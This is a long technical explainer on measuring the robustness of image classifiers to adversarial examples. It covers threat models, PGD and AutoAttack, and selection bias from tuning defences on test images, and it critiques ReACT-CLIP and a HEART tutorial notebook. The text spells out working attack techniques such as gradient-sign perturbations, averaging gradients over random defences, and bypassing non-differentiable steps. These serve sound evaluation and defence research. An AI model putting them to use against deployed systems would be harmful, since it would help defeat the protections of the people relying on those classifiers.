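# Evaluating adversarial defences without selecting them on the test data used for reporting

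## How a defence against adversarial examples is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer to it. Image classifiers are the standard case, and most methods for measuring resistance were developed for them. A defence is any change to a model or its surroundings meant to keep the model correct under attack. Hardening means applying a defence to an existing model, for example by retraining it on attacked images. To test whether hardening worked, a developer attacks the model before and after hardening and compares the share of images it still classifies correctly. The measured share can be too high because the attack was too weak or, independently, because the developer chose the defence using the same images later used to score it.

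The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, labelled the altered picture "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). They explained the effect using a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The output can therefore change a lot even when $\varepsilon$ is too small to see, because $n$ runs into the thousands.

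### The threat model

A robustness score is meaningless without a statement of what the attacker may do, which security researchers call the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of mistake counts. The maker of a malware filter, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

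The attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. For images the common measure is the maximum norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers, sets $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. These budgets are eight and four steps on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. Researchers choose budgets this small so that the true label stays the same and any change in the model's answer is an error.

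Real attackers do not keep to such a budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes attackers who got past a commercial phishing detector by cropping, masking and blurring images. Carlini and colleagues agree but defend the small budget as a minimum test, because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions, even though passing it does not guarantee robustness under those conditions.

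A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its defence, including weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind. Evaluators nevertheless tend to assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A white-box attacker can do whatever a black-box attacker can, so a defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box attack.

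### Robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it

Take $n$ labelled test images $(x_i, y_i)$ and a classifier $f$. Clean accuracy is the share that $f$ labels correctly when nobody interferes. For robust accuracy, an image counts only if $f$ labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

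The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a single harmful $\delta$ brings the minimum to 0. Since $\delta = 0$ lies within the budget, an image that the model misclassifies without any attack also counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The *Glossary* of HEART, a Python library for testing models under attack, separately defines "adversarial accuracy" over only the images that the model got right before the attack. By this definition, a model with 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy has an adversarial accuracy of 50%.

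*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed on RobustBench at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 and found 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Papers on new defences usually report both accuracies, but Bunzel objects that they leave out an unhardened model's scores for comparison. The hardened models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture.

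Nobody computes the minimum exactly for a network of useful size. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), the attacker may move all of them at once, and Croce and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. What an evaluator can do is run an attack, which returns one perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image. The outcome at that one point cannot lie below the minimum over all points:

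$$\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\right]\;\ge\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

The inequality still holds after averaging, so the accuracy left after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the images tested. It is exact only if the attack succeeded wherever success was possible. The difference between the measured accuracy and the robust accuracy is the attack error. A developer cannot determine this error from the result, because an image that survives may be safe or the search may have got stuck. Some defences make getting stuck more likely through gradient masking, which leaves the harmful perturbations in place but makes the gradients useless for finding them.

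Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for a given image, that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds off their leaderboard because they are often far below the true robust accuracy. As Carlini and colleagues stress, each proof also covers only the image it was made for, and a deployed classifier will see different images.

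Using several attacks together tightens the upper bound, provided the evaluator counts an image as a failure if any of the attacks fools the model on it. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 3 and another on images 3 to 5. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but together they fool the model on five images, so the bound is 50%. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench scores, combines its attacks this way by running each one only on the images where the earlier attacks failed.

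### Projected gradient descent

The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to harden them. It relies on the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is small when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to raise it:

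1. Start from a random $\delta$, with every entry somewhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at the current attacked image $x+\delta$.
3. Move every entry of $\delta$ by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip: set any entry that has passed $\pm\varepsilon$ back to the limit, and keep $x+\delta$ within the range of valid pixel values.
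5. Return to the gradient computation, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In one line, leaving out the pixel range, the update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. A pixel value of 120 can therefore change to anything from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient there is positive, the next step raises it to 127. If the gradient stays positive, the following step raises it to 129, and clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative as the other pixels change, the value drops to 126.

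The attack needs only the sign of the gradient because each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. If the loss were linear, the best attack would change every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step from the original image. PGD improves on it by recomputing the gradient after every small step. Mądry and colleagues print the update with the gradient taken at the original image $x$, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which gives the same iteration without the random start, takes it at the current attacked image. If the gradient were fixed at $x$, every step would point the same way, and after enough steps the clipping would produce the same image that FGSM reaches in one.

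Mądry and colleagues tested one hardened CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with the same weights and the same budget:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy of the network | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

The FGSM figure overestimates robust accuracy by at least 10.3 points, since 20 steps of PGD lowered the same network's accuracy to 45.8%. A developer who had tested only perturbations made for an ordinary network could have reported 86%. More random starts also strengthen the attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered another hardened network's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

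### Adversarial training

Once an attack is a maximisation, hardening a model against it becomes a minimisation wrapped around that maximisation. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution that the images come from. In practice the developer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD against the current weights, updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, and moves on to the next batch. The perturbations have to be new each time, because old ones may stop working once the weights have moved. A theorem of Danskin's justifies the update for smooth losses and exact inner maxima. Real networks offer neither, and Mądry and colleagues rest their case on the observation that the loss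 on attacked images falls steadily all the same.

A defence's robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to train it. A network trained with FGSM at a large budget fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it.

### Training, validation and test sets

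A model's accuracy on the images used to train or select it is a poor guide to its accuracy on others, so developers split their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set, which they keep out of training, to choose among models, settings and defences. They use the test set only to compute the score they report.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the sets in this order on MNIST. While they were training a network to resist adversarial examples, its error on clean validation images levelled off, so they used its error on attacked validation images to decide how long to train. They then retrained on all 60,000 training images for that long and reported an error of 0.782% on the clean test images, averaged over five runs.

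HEART describes CIFAR-10 as 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with no separate validation set. A developer who wants a validation set must take it from the training images. Otherwise, the only unused images available for choosing a defence are those in the test set.

There is plenty to choose:

- The checkpoint, meaning which of the copies saved during training to keep.
- Hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the number of PGD steps or the weight on clean as against attacked images. (Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two equally and stayed with this first guess.)
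- The detection threshold, for defences that refuse suspicious inputs. A strict threshold stops more attacks and turns away more honest inputs, and Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the whole trade-off.
- Which defence to keep, after trying, say, adversarial training, JPEG compression of incoming images and a smoothing filter.

A developer can make all of these choices on validation images. Making them on test images is a form of fitting, even if no weight ever changes in response to a test image. The selected candidate will have done well partly by luck on those particular images, which inflates its score. This inflation is called selection bias, and its size depends on how many candidates the developer compares and on how many images.

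### Why the attacker may optimise on the test set and the defender may not

The attacker is allowed to use the test images and their true labels because of how robust accuracy is defined. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample". Let $g_f(x,y)$ be the minimum in the formula, which is 1 if $f$ withstands every allowed perturbation of $x$ and 0 if it does not. For a given model, this value is fixed for each image, and searching for a harmful perturbation does not change it. Anyone can also verify a successful attack, at least if the model is deterministic, by running the model on $x+\delta$ and checking that the label is wrong and the change is within budget. An attacker who tries a thousand step sizes and keeps whichever works on each image therefore only brings the measured value closer to $g_f(x,y)$.

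Some attackers fit one universal perturbation to a whole set of images, aiming to make the model misclassify most of them. Each misclassified image counts against the model, even though the perturbation was fitted to it. But to claim that the perturbation works on other images, the attacker needs to test it on images that were not used to fit it.

The defender is always in that position, because every choice the developer makes changes $f$, and the developer wants to know how $f$ will do on images that nobody has collected yet:

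$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[g_f(x,y)\right]$$

If the developer fixed $f$ without using the test images, the average $\hat R(f)$ over those images differs from $R(f)$ only by random sampling error, which averages to zero. At a robust accuracy of 53%, the standard error is about half a point with 10,000 images and about five points with 100. If the developer picked $f$ because it did well on those images, the score will tend to be too high.

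Let $A(f)$ be the accuracy that the developer actually measures under attack. Its distance from the truth then splits in two:

$$A(f)-R(f)=\underbrace{\left[A(f)-\hat R(f)\right]}_{\text{attack error}}+\underbrace{\left[\hat R(f)-R(f)\right]}_{\text{sampling error and selection bias}}$$

A stronger attack lowers $A(f)$ towards $\hat R(f)$ but not below it. Even a perfect attack would measure robust accuracy on the same images the developer used to choose the defence, so the selection bias would remain. Fresh test images remove that bias, but the score will still be too high if the developer attacks them with FGSM alone.

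## What toolkits offer for choosing attacks, hardening a model and comparing results

Developers seldom write such attacks from scratch. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM started, provides dozens of attacks and defences through one interface. The LF AI & Data Foundation now hosts it, according to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*. In June 2026, pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, still listed version 1.20.1 from July 2025 as the latest. Version 1.20.0 dropped support for two frameworks that older code may use, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, although ART's documentation still lists both.

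HEART is a selection of ART's methods for people who test models for the US Department of Defense. It adds guides, a graphical interface and compatibility with MAITE, a set of conventions that lets several of the department's testing tools share models and datasets. HEART's *Explanations* showed version 0.7.0 in July 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built Dioptra to run and track experiments, so that a researcher can swap one attack, defence, model or dataset for another and still reproduce every run. NIST's *Motivation* says this is needed because of the "combinatorial explosion" of possible pairings.

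A before-and-after comparison in ART or HEART takes four steps:

1. Wrap the model. The developer places it in a classifier object, through which every attack can request predictions and gradients in the same way, whether the model runs in PyTorch, TensorFlow or scikit-learn. A separate wrapper for black-box work exposes predictions only.
2. Attack it. The developer passes in labelled images and a budget, gets attacked images back, and computes clean and robust accuracy.
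3. Defend it, by retraining the weights or by attaching a filter or detector.
4. Attack and measure again.

Small mistakes in step 2 can produce misleadingly high scores. For example, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If they run from 0 to 255, a budget of 0.031 allows a change of only about a thirtieth of one brightness level, so robust accuracy will be almost equal to clean accuracy. HEART's glossary defines "attack failure" as an attack that finishes normally but performs badly, and makes the tester responsible for checking for it.

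### Choosing a white-box attack

Evaluators should choose the norm and the budget from the threat model, before they know what the defence can withstand. Under the maximum norm, every pixel may change a little. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, limits the square root of the summed squared changes. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can use the whole budget on a few pixels. Robustness in one norm carries over poorly to others. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all hardened under the maximum norm, against five kinds of perturbation. Accuracy under the worst kind was on average 23.5 points lower than under the maximum norm alone. The size of the drop depends on the budgets, because there is no fixed way to convert a budget in one norm into an equivalent budget in another.

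A classifier fails if it gives any wrong label, so an untargeted attack is appropriate for measuring robust accuracy. Targeted attacks can still strengthen the test. On CIFAR-10, a developer can target each of the nine wrong labels in turn and count the image as misclassified if any attempt succeeds. This sometimes succeeds on images where a single untargeted attack fails.

The choice of loss can make an attack fail. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A network computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. Suppose that the logits for three labels are 5, 4 and 1, with the correct label at 5, and that a defence multiplies them all by 1,000. This changes neither the predictions nor the model's robustness. But the correct label now leads by 1,000, so its probability rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary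 computer arithmetic. The gradient becomes zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. HEART's glossary lists this kind of numerical underflow among the causes of attack failure.

Another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the problem by working on the logits directly:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 4 and 1, the loss is $-1/4$. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels. The loss is positive when the model gives a wrong label.

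Talluri's default for PGD is 100 steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. No fixed number of steps or restarts is right for every defence, and the only drawback of adding more is the extra computing time, so the developer should keep adding them until the measured accuracy stops falling. Auto-PGD, a variant in ART, removes the need to tune the step size because it begins with large steps and halves them whenever progress stalls.

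Some defences add random noise or random crops to each input, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Attackers can respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws at every step, which is called expectation over transformation. ART has modules for doing this with rotations, crops, noise and changes of brightness. The developer also has to decide how many draws count as an attack. If a perturbation fools a random defence one time in ten, the defence will usually withstand a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the image 20 times succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws.

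Other defences contain a step with no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can run the real compression when computing the prediction, but treat the compressed image as identical to the original when computing the gradient. The two images are nearly the same, so the resulting direction is usually good enough for the attack. The attacker can also use a method that needs no gradients, such as HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels.

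### AutoAttack

AutoAttack spares the developer most of these choices. For an ordinary deterministic classifier, the developer sets only the norm and the budget. As Talluri lists them, its four components are:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which still works when large logits have flattened the cross-entropy.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another label's territory, where PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget.
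- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

If $\delta_i^{(k)}$ is the perturbation that attack $k$ finds for image $i$, the reported accuracy is

$$A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{k=1,\dots,4}\mathbf{1}\left[f\big(x_i+\delta_i^{(k)}\big)=y_i\right]$$

Suppose a model labels 8,700 of 10,000 test images correctly. The first attack fools it on 3,400 of them, so the second runs only on the other 5,300. If the second attack adds 200 successes, the third 10 and the fourth none, 5,090 images survive and the score is 50.9%. Averaging the success rates of the four attacks would give a much higher score, because a weak attack would raise it. Taking the minimum, which counts an image only if it survives every attack, means that a weak attack adds running time but cannot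 raise the score.

The score remains an upper bound. Talluri cites the later Margin Decomposition attack, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack is also a fixed set of attacks, and a defence with an unusual random or non-differentiable part may need an attack designed for it.

### Auto-ART

Auto-ART, Talluri's open-source framework, adds a screening stage before the expensive attacks. It checks for gradient masking with three signals and raises a flag if at least two of them exceed a threshold:

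- The average length of the loss gradient with respect to the input.
- The gap between white-box and black-box results. A black-box attack that does clearly better than a white-box one is a strong sign of masking, since a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- How much the gradient changes when the developer adds a little noise to the image.

The second signal is the most convincing. Under Talluri's definition, the first detects large gradients, so it would miss a defence that masks gradients by flattening the loss until they vanish.

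Auto-ART also computes a quick score called RDI from the network's last internal layer, by comparing the distance between classes with the spread within each class. On the ten RobustBench models, RDI and full AutoAttack ranked about nine in ten pairs in the same order. After screening, Auto-ART uses a stored record of earlier results to choose attacks, starting with fast ones and moving to exhaustive ones. It changes the mix if screening raised a flag.

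Talluri reports that screening detects 92% of masking cases, or 11 of 12 configurations already known to mask gradients (95% confidence interval 64% to 100%). Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length by its detection rate on those same 12 configurations, so the figure has the same selection bias as results from a defence tuned on test images. Because all 12 were masking cases, the false alarm rate could not be measured.

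Other numbers in the paper are inconsistent. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but in the experiments it is 11.2 points. Talluri reports that full AutoAttack takes about 360 GPU-seconds per model in one place and 5,420 seconds for the largest network in another, which makes the claimed thirtyfold speed-up hard to interpret. The ablation removes the screening signals one at a time but leaves the attack selector in place, so it does not show whether automatic selection finds stronger attacks than a fixed list would.

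Talluri produced all of these results, using only CIFAR-10 models. Until someone else reproduces them, a flag from Auto-ART is a good reason to try stronger attacks on a model, but the absence of a flag is not evidence that the model's gradients are sound.

### Kinds of hardening and the data they need

The Linux Foundation sorts ART's defences into five families: trainers, preprocessors, postprocessors, detectors and transformers (which replace the model with a modified one). ART also offers certification methods. Most kinds require data to build, and all have settings that the developer must choose, usually using additional data.

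| Kind of hardening | Data needed to build it | Settings left to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Labelled training images, attacked afresh in every batch | Checkpoint, budget, number of steps, weight on clean images |
| Simple preprocessing (JPEG compression, smoothing) | None | Compression quality, size of the smoothing window |
| Generative preprocessing (DefenseGAN, PixelDefend) | Clean images, without labels | How far to alter the input |
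| Detectors | Clean images and usually attacked ones | Alarm threshold |
| Distillation | Training images with a first network's output probabilities | Temperature, which controls how soft those probabilities are |
| Certified defences | Labelled training images, often with added noise | Noise level or size of the certified region |

Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first network's output probabilities. This was meant to smooth the model, but Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence in 2017 with an optimisation-based attack.

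Unlike other defences, certified defences come with a proof of robustness. In randomised smoothing, the best-known method, the model classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under that noise, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the certified radius is 0.64. The software estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. Certification removes attack error because it involves no attack, but it does not remove selection bias. A developer who tries ten values of $\sigma$ on the test images and reports the best certified accuracy is still selecting the defence on the data used for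 reporting.

Defences that need no training can raise the same problem. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) presents a "training-free" defence for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written class names. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called its feature. The defence averages the features of ten noisy copies of the image, then moves the original feature towards and beyond that average to try to undo the attack. It sets the amount of noise according to how strongly the feature reacts to two trial amounts. If a suspicion score stays below 0.7, the defence leaves the feature unchanged.

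The method changes no weights, but Malik and colleagues still had to choose its noise level and threshold. To set the noise level, they attacked Caltech256 images at four budgets, found the level that gave the highest defended accuracy at each, and fitted a straight line through the four points. Caltech256 is also one of the 12 test sets behind their headline averages, and they scored the defence on all 30,607 of its images, so the calibration images were also test images. They justify the threshold of 0.7 by comparing seven thresholds on the same 12-dataset averages that they report.

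This probably inflated the scores only a little. Across the seven thresholds, accuracy at 1/255 ranges from 55.3% to 59.6%, and accuracy at the three larger budgets varies by less than a point. On ImageNet and four of its variants, which were not used for calibration, the defence kept 41% to 43% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.8% without an attack. If most of the defence's effect had come from fitting to Caltech256, the effect should have been smaller on these datasets. The larger doubt about ReACT-CLIP concerns the attacks.

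### Reused and recrafted attacks

After attacking the original model, a developer has the attacked images in memory as an array and can pass them to the hardened model with one line of code, which is a reused attack. In a recrafted attack, the developer runs the attack again, with gradients that pass through the hardened model and its defence. The two can give very different results. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 86.0% accurate under a reused attack but 45.8% accurate under a recrafted one.

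Reused attacks show only whether a defence stops an attacker who does not know about it. Malik and colleagues explicitly adopt this threat model. They computed every attack on undefended CLIP, arguing that an attacker may have the public model without knowing what a user has added to it, and they note that competing defences make the same assumption. Undefended CLIP's accuracy fell to 3.4% at a budget of 1/255 and to 0.02% at 16/255. With ReACT-CLIP, accuracy stayed at around 60% throughout.

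The AutoAttack results reported for ReACT-CLIP also use adversarial examples computed on the undefended model. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on the hardened model itself, so readers who know it from there could easily take this for a much harder test than it was. To attack ReACT-CLIP directly, an attacker would average gradients over the random noise and replace the hard gate with a smooth one, as with any random or non-differentiable defence.

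The published figures show a sign of attack error. Under PGD with 100 steps, averaged over nine datasets, ReACT-CLIP scored 58.99% at 1/255 and 64.25% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The reported score at 16/255 is therefore at least 5.26 points too high, and a recrafted attack might lower it much further.

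A developer comparing two models should generate a new attack against each. They can also test each model on the adversarial images made for the other, since these occasionally succeed where the new attack fails, and keep the worst result for each image.

### Which images to count

HEART calculates adversarial accuracy over only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. This makes it a poor basis for comparing two models, because the denominator depends on each model's clean accuracy. Suppose a model has 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy, and a defence lowers clean accuracy to 60% but leaves robust accuracy at 40%. Adversarial accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, even though the defended model classifies no more attacked images correctly and makes twice as many mistakes on clean images.

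Counting all images can also give misleading results when the attacks are reused. Malik and colleagues found this problem in two earlier defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP, which also average noisy copies and push the feature past the average. CLIP without a defence classifies 66.5% of the clean test images correctly. With a strong enough push, the two defences reached a "robust" accuracy of 73.5% at 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. Neither figure can be right, because robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy.

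The extra points came from images that CLIP had misclassified before the attack. If the feature is a position on a line, with the correct label to the right of zero, a misclassified image might start at −1. The attack, which always pushes away from the correct label, moves it to −6. The average of the noisy copies lies part of the way back, say at −3. The defence moves the feature 2.4 times the distance from −6 to −3, to +1.2, which is on the correct side. Without the attack, the average would have been close to −1 and the image would have stayed misclassified. The attack used the true label, so reversing the attack gave the defence information about that label.

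Malik and colleagues call this label leakage. To test this explanation, they took the images that CLIP misclassified, about a third of more than 140,000, and applied the correction with and without an attack. Up to two-thirds of these images became correct with the attack, adding about 22 points of accuracy, but almost none did without it.

The 85.3% comes from a push of 2.4, twice the published setting of 1.2. At the published setting, leakage inflated Defend-CLIP's accuracy by 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. But this error grows with the push, so a developer who tuned the push by this score would always pick the largest value available. The same leakage would inflate the score on new validation images, so using them would not help.

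Malik and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and passing the others through the defence unchanged. A more general remedy is to run the defended model on the clean image as well as the attacked one, and count the image as a failure if either answer is wrong. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which includes "no change" among the allowed attacks. The remedy would have removed nearly all the leakage in AOM and Defend-CLIP, and it does not need the undefended model.

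### What the toolkits record about data splits

ART's functions for training, attacking and scoring accept images and labels from the developer, but the pixel arrays don't indicate whether they are training, validation or test data. ART lists modules for attacks, defences, wrappers, metrics and data generators, but none for managing data splits. HEART's glossary has no entry for a validation set. Its introduction includes a promise of "assessment quality assurance in the form of metadata" but no details of what the metadata contain.

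The published Auto-ART algorithm takes one set of images and labels as input and includes no other data for screening, attacking or evaluating defences. Talluri's sample configuration file specifies the model, the budgets, the defences to try and the pass mark, but not the data for each stage. A developer who follows this file and keeps the best of its three defences will have chosen that defence on the same images used to score it.

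Dioptra comes closest to solving this problem because it is designed to make experiments traceable. If a developer registered the validation and test images as separate datasets, an auditor could use the log to check which set each run used. NIST describes the dataset as a replaceable component and does not mention splits, so users have to keep the two sets separate themselves.

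## A toolkit tutorial that trains, tunes and scores on the same twelve images

HEART's tutorial *How to Create Defenses* takes beginners through six defences in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The code loads the first twelve images of a test split, and the reader then attacks, trains, tunes and scores nearly every defence on those twelve images.

The images are satellite photographs from the xView dataset, in six classes such as building, oil tanker and fishing vessel. The model is a ResNet-18, a standard image network, already trained on xView. The notebook's introduction mentions AutoAttack and a different dataset, VisDrone, but the code uses neither. The main attack is PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.03 on pixel values from 0 to 1, just under the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10.

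The notebook prints its scores as decimals such as 0.5833333333333334. With twelve images that means 7 correct, and one image more or less moves the score by 8.3 points. As counts out of twelve, the results are:

| Defence | Attack | Model used to compute the attack | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PGD, 10 steps | Undefended | 9 | 4 |
| None | HopSkipJump | Undefended | 9 | 6 |
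| Adversarial training | PGD, 10 steps | Undefended | 9 | 7 |
| Adversarial training | PGD, 10 steps | Hardened | 9 | 4 |
| JPEG compression | PGD, 10 steps | Undefended | 7 | 7 |
| Total-variation minimisation | PGD, 10 steps | Undefended | – | 8 |
| Total-variation minimisation | HopSkipJump | Undefended | – | 6 |
| Defensive distillation | PGD, 5 steps | Undefended | 10 | 5 |

The second row and the two dashes differ from the notebook's own labels, which are wrong in those places.

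### Adversarial training

HEART's developers harden the model on the same twelve images they use to test it. In each of 20 passes, the code attacks all twelve with PGD and trains the network on the results. The training attack has a budget of 0.3, ten times the test budget, but its ten steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.1. The developers then score the hardened model on attacked images made before the training, and it gets 7 right, up from 4. When they rerun the attack against the hardened model, the model gets 4 right, the same as before the training.

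This step combines two errors, training on test data and reusing an attack. HEART's developers acknowledge the first, explaining that accuracy rises because the model overfits the images used in training. But overfitting to the twelve images would not explain the drop back to 4. A network that had memorised how to resist attacks on these images would also resist a recrafted attack on them and fail only on new images, whereas this network fails on the images it trained on. The more likely reason for the 7 is that the network changed enough for the old perturbations to stop working.

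The training may not have changed the weights at all. Fleuret's *PyTorch optimizers* describes an optimiser, the component that updates the weights, as operating on a particular collection of parameters. The notebook creates an optimiser for the original model, then copies the model and trains the copy with that optimiser. The wrapper in HEART (2024) passes the copy and the optimiser to ART unchanged. Unless ART connects the optimiser to the copy's parameters, the copy keeps its old weights.

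A ResNet-18 can still behave differently after such training because its batch-normalisation layers keep running averages of the signals that pass through them, and they update these without an optimiser. This would fit all three results: the clean score stays at 9, the old attack loses some of its effect, and a new attack works as well as before. A developer could confirm or rule this out by comparing the weights before and after training.

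### What a score out of twelve can show

Even a well-trained defence would be hard to judge on twelve images. If a model gets $k$ of $n$ images right, so that $\hat p = k/n$, the Wilson interval gives a range of true accuracies compatible with the result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. With 4 of 12 correct, the midpoint is 0.374 and the half-width 0.236, so the interval runs from 14% to 61%. With 7 of 12 correct, it runs from 32% to 81%. Any true accuracy between 32% and 61% is compatible with both scores.

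Since both scores come from the same images, the developer can also run a more sensitive test by comparing the two models image by image. In the best case for the defence, three images changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would be in the same direction one time in four ($2 \times 0.5^3$). With no images changing from right to wrong, a defence would have to correct at least six of the twelve to pass the usual 5% threshold.

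These calculations cover only chance variation between samples of images. They assume the developer drew the images at random and fixed the model beforehand. The notebook instead takes the first twelve images in the file, which may over-represent some classes if the file is sorted, and trains the hardened model on them. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty about new images.

### Preprocessing scored on old attacks

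JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it may remove part of a perturbation before the image reaches the model. At quality 50, the defended model gets 7 clean and 7 attacked images right.

The notebook calls the metric's update function twice in the JPEG test, then uses the same metric object for total variation. In the source code of HEART (2024), each call overwrites the previous result rather than adding to a running total, so every attacked score comes from a single pass over the twelve images.

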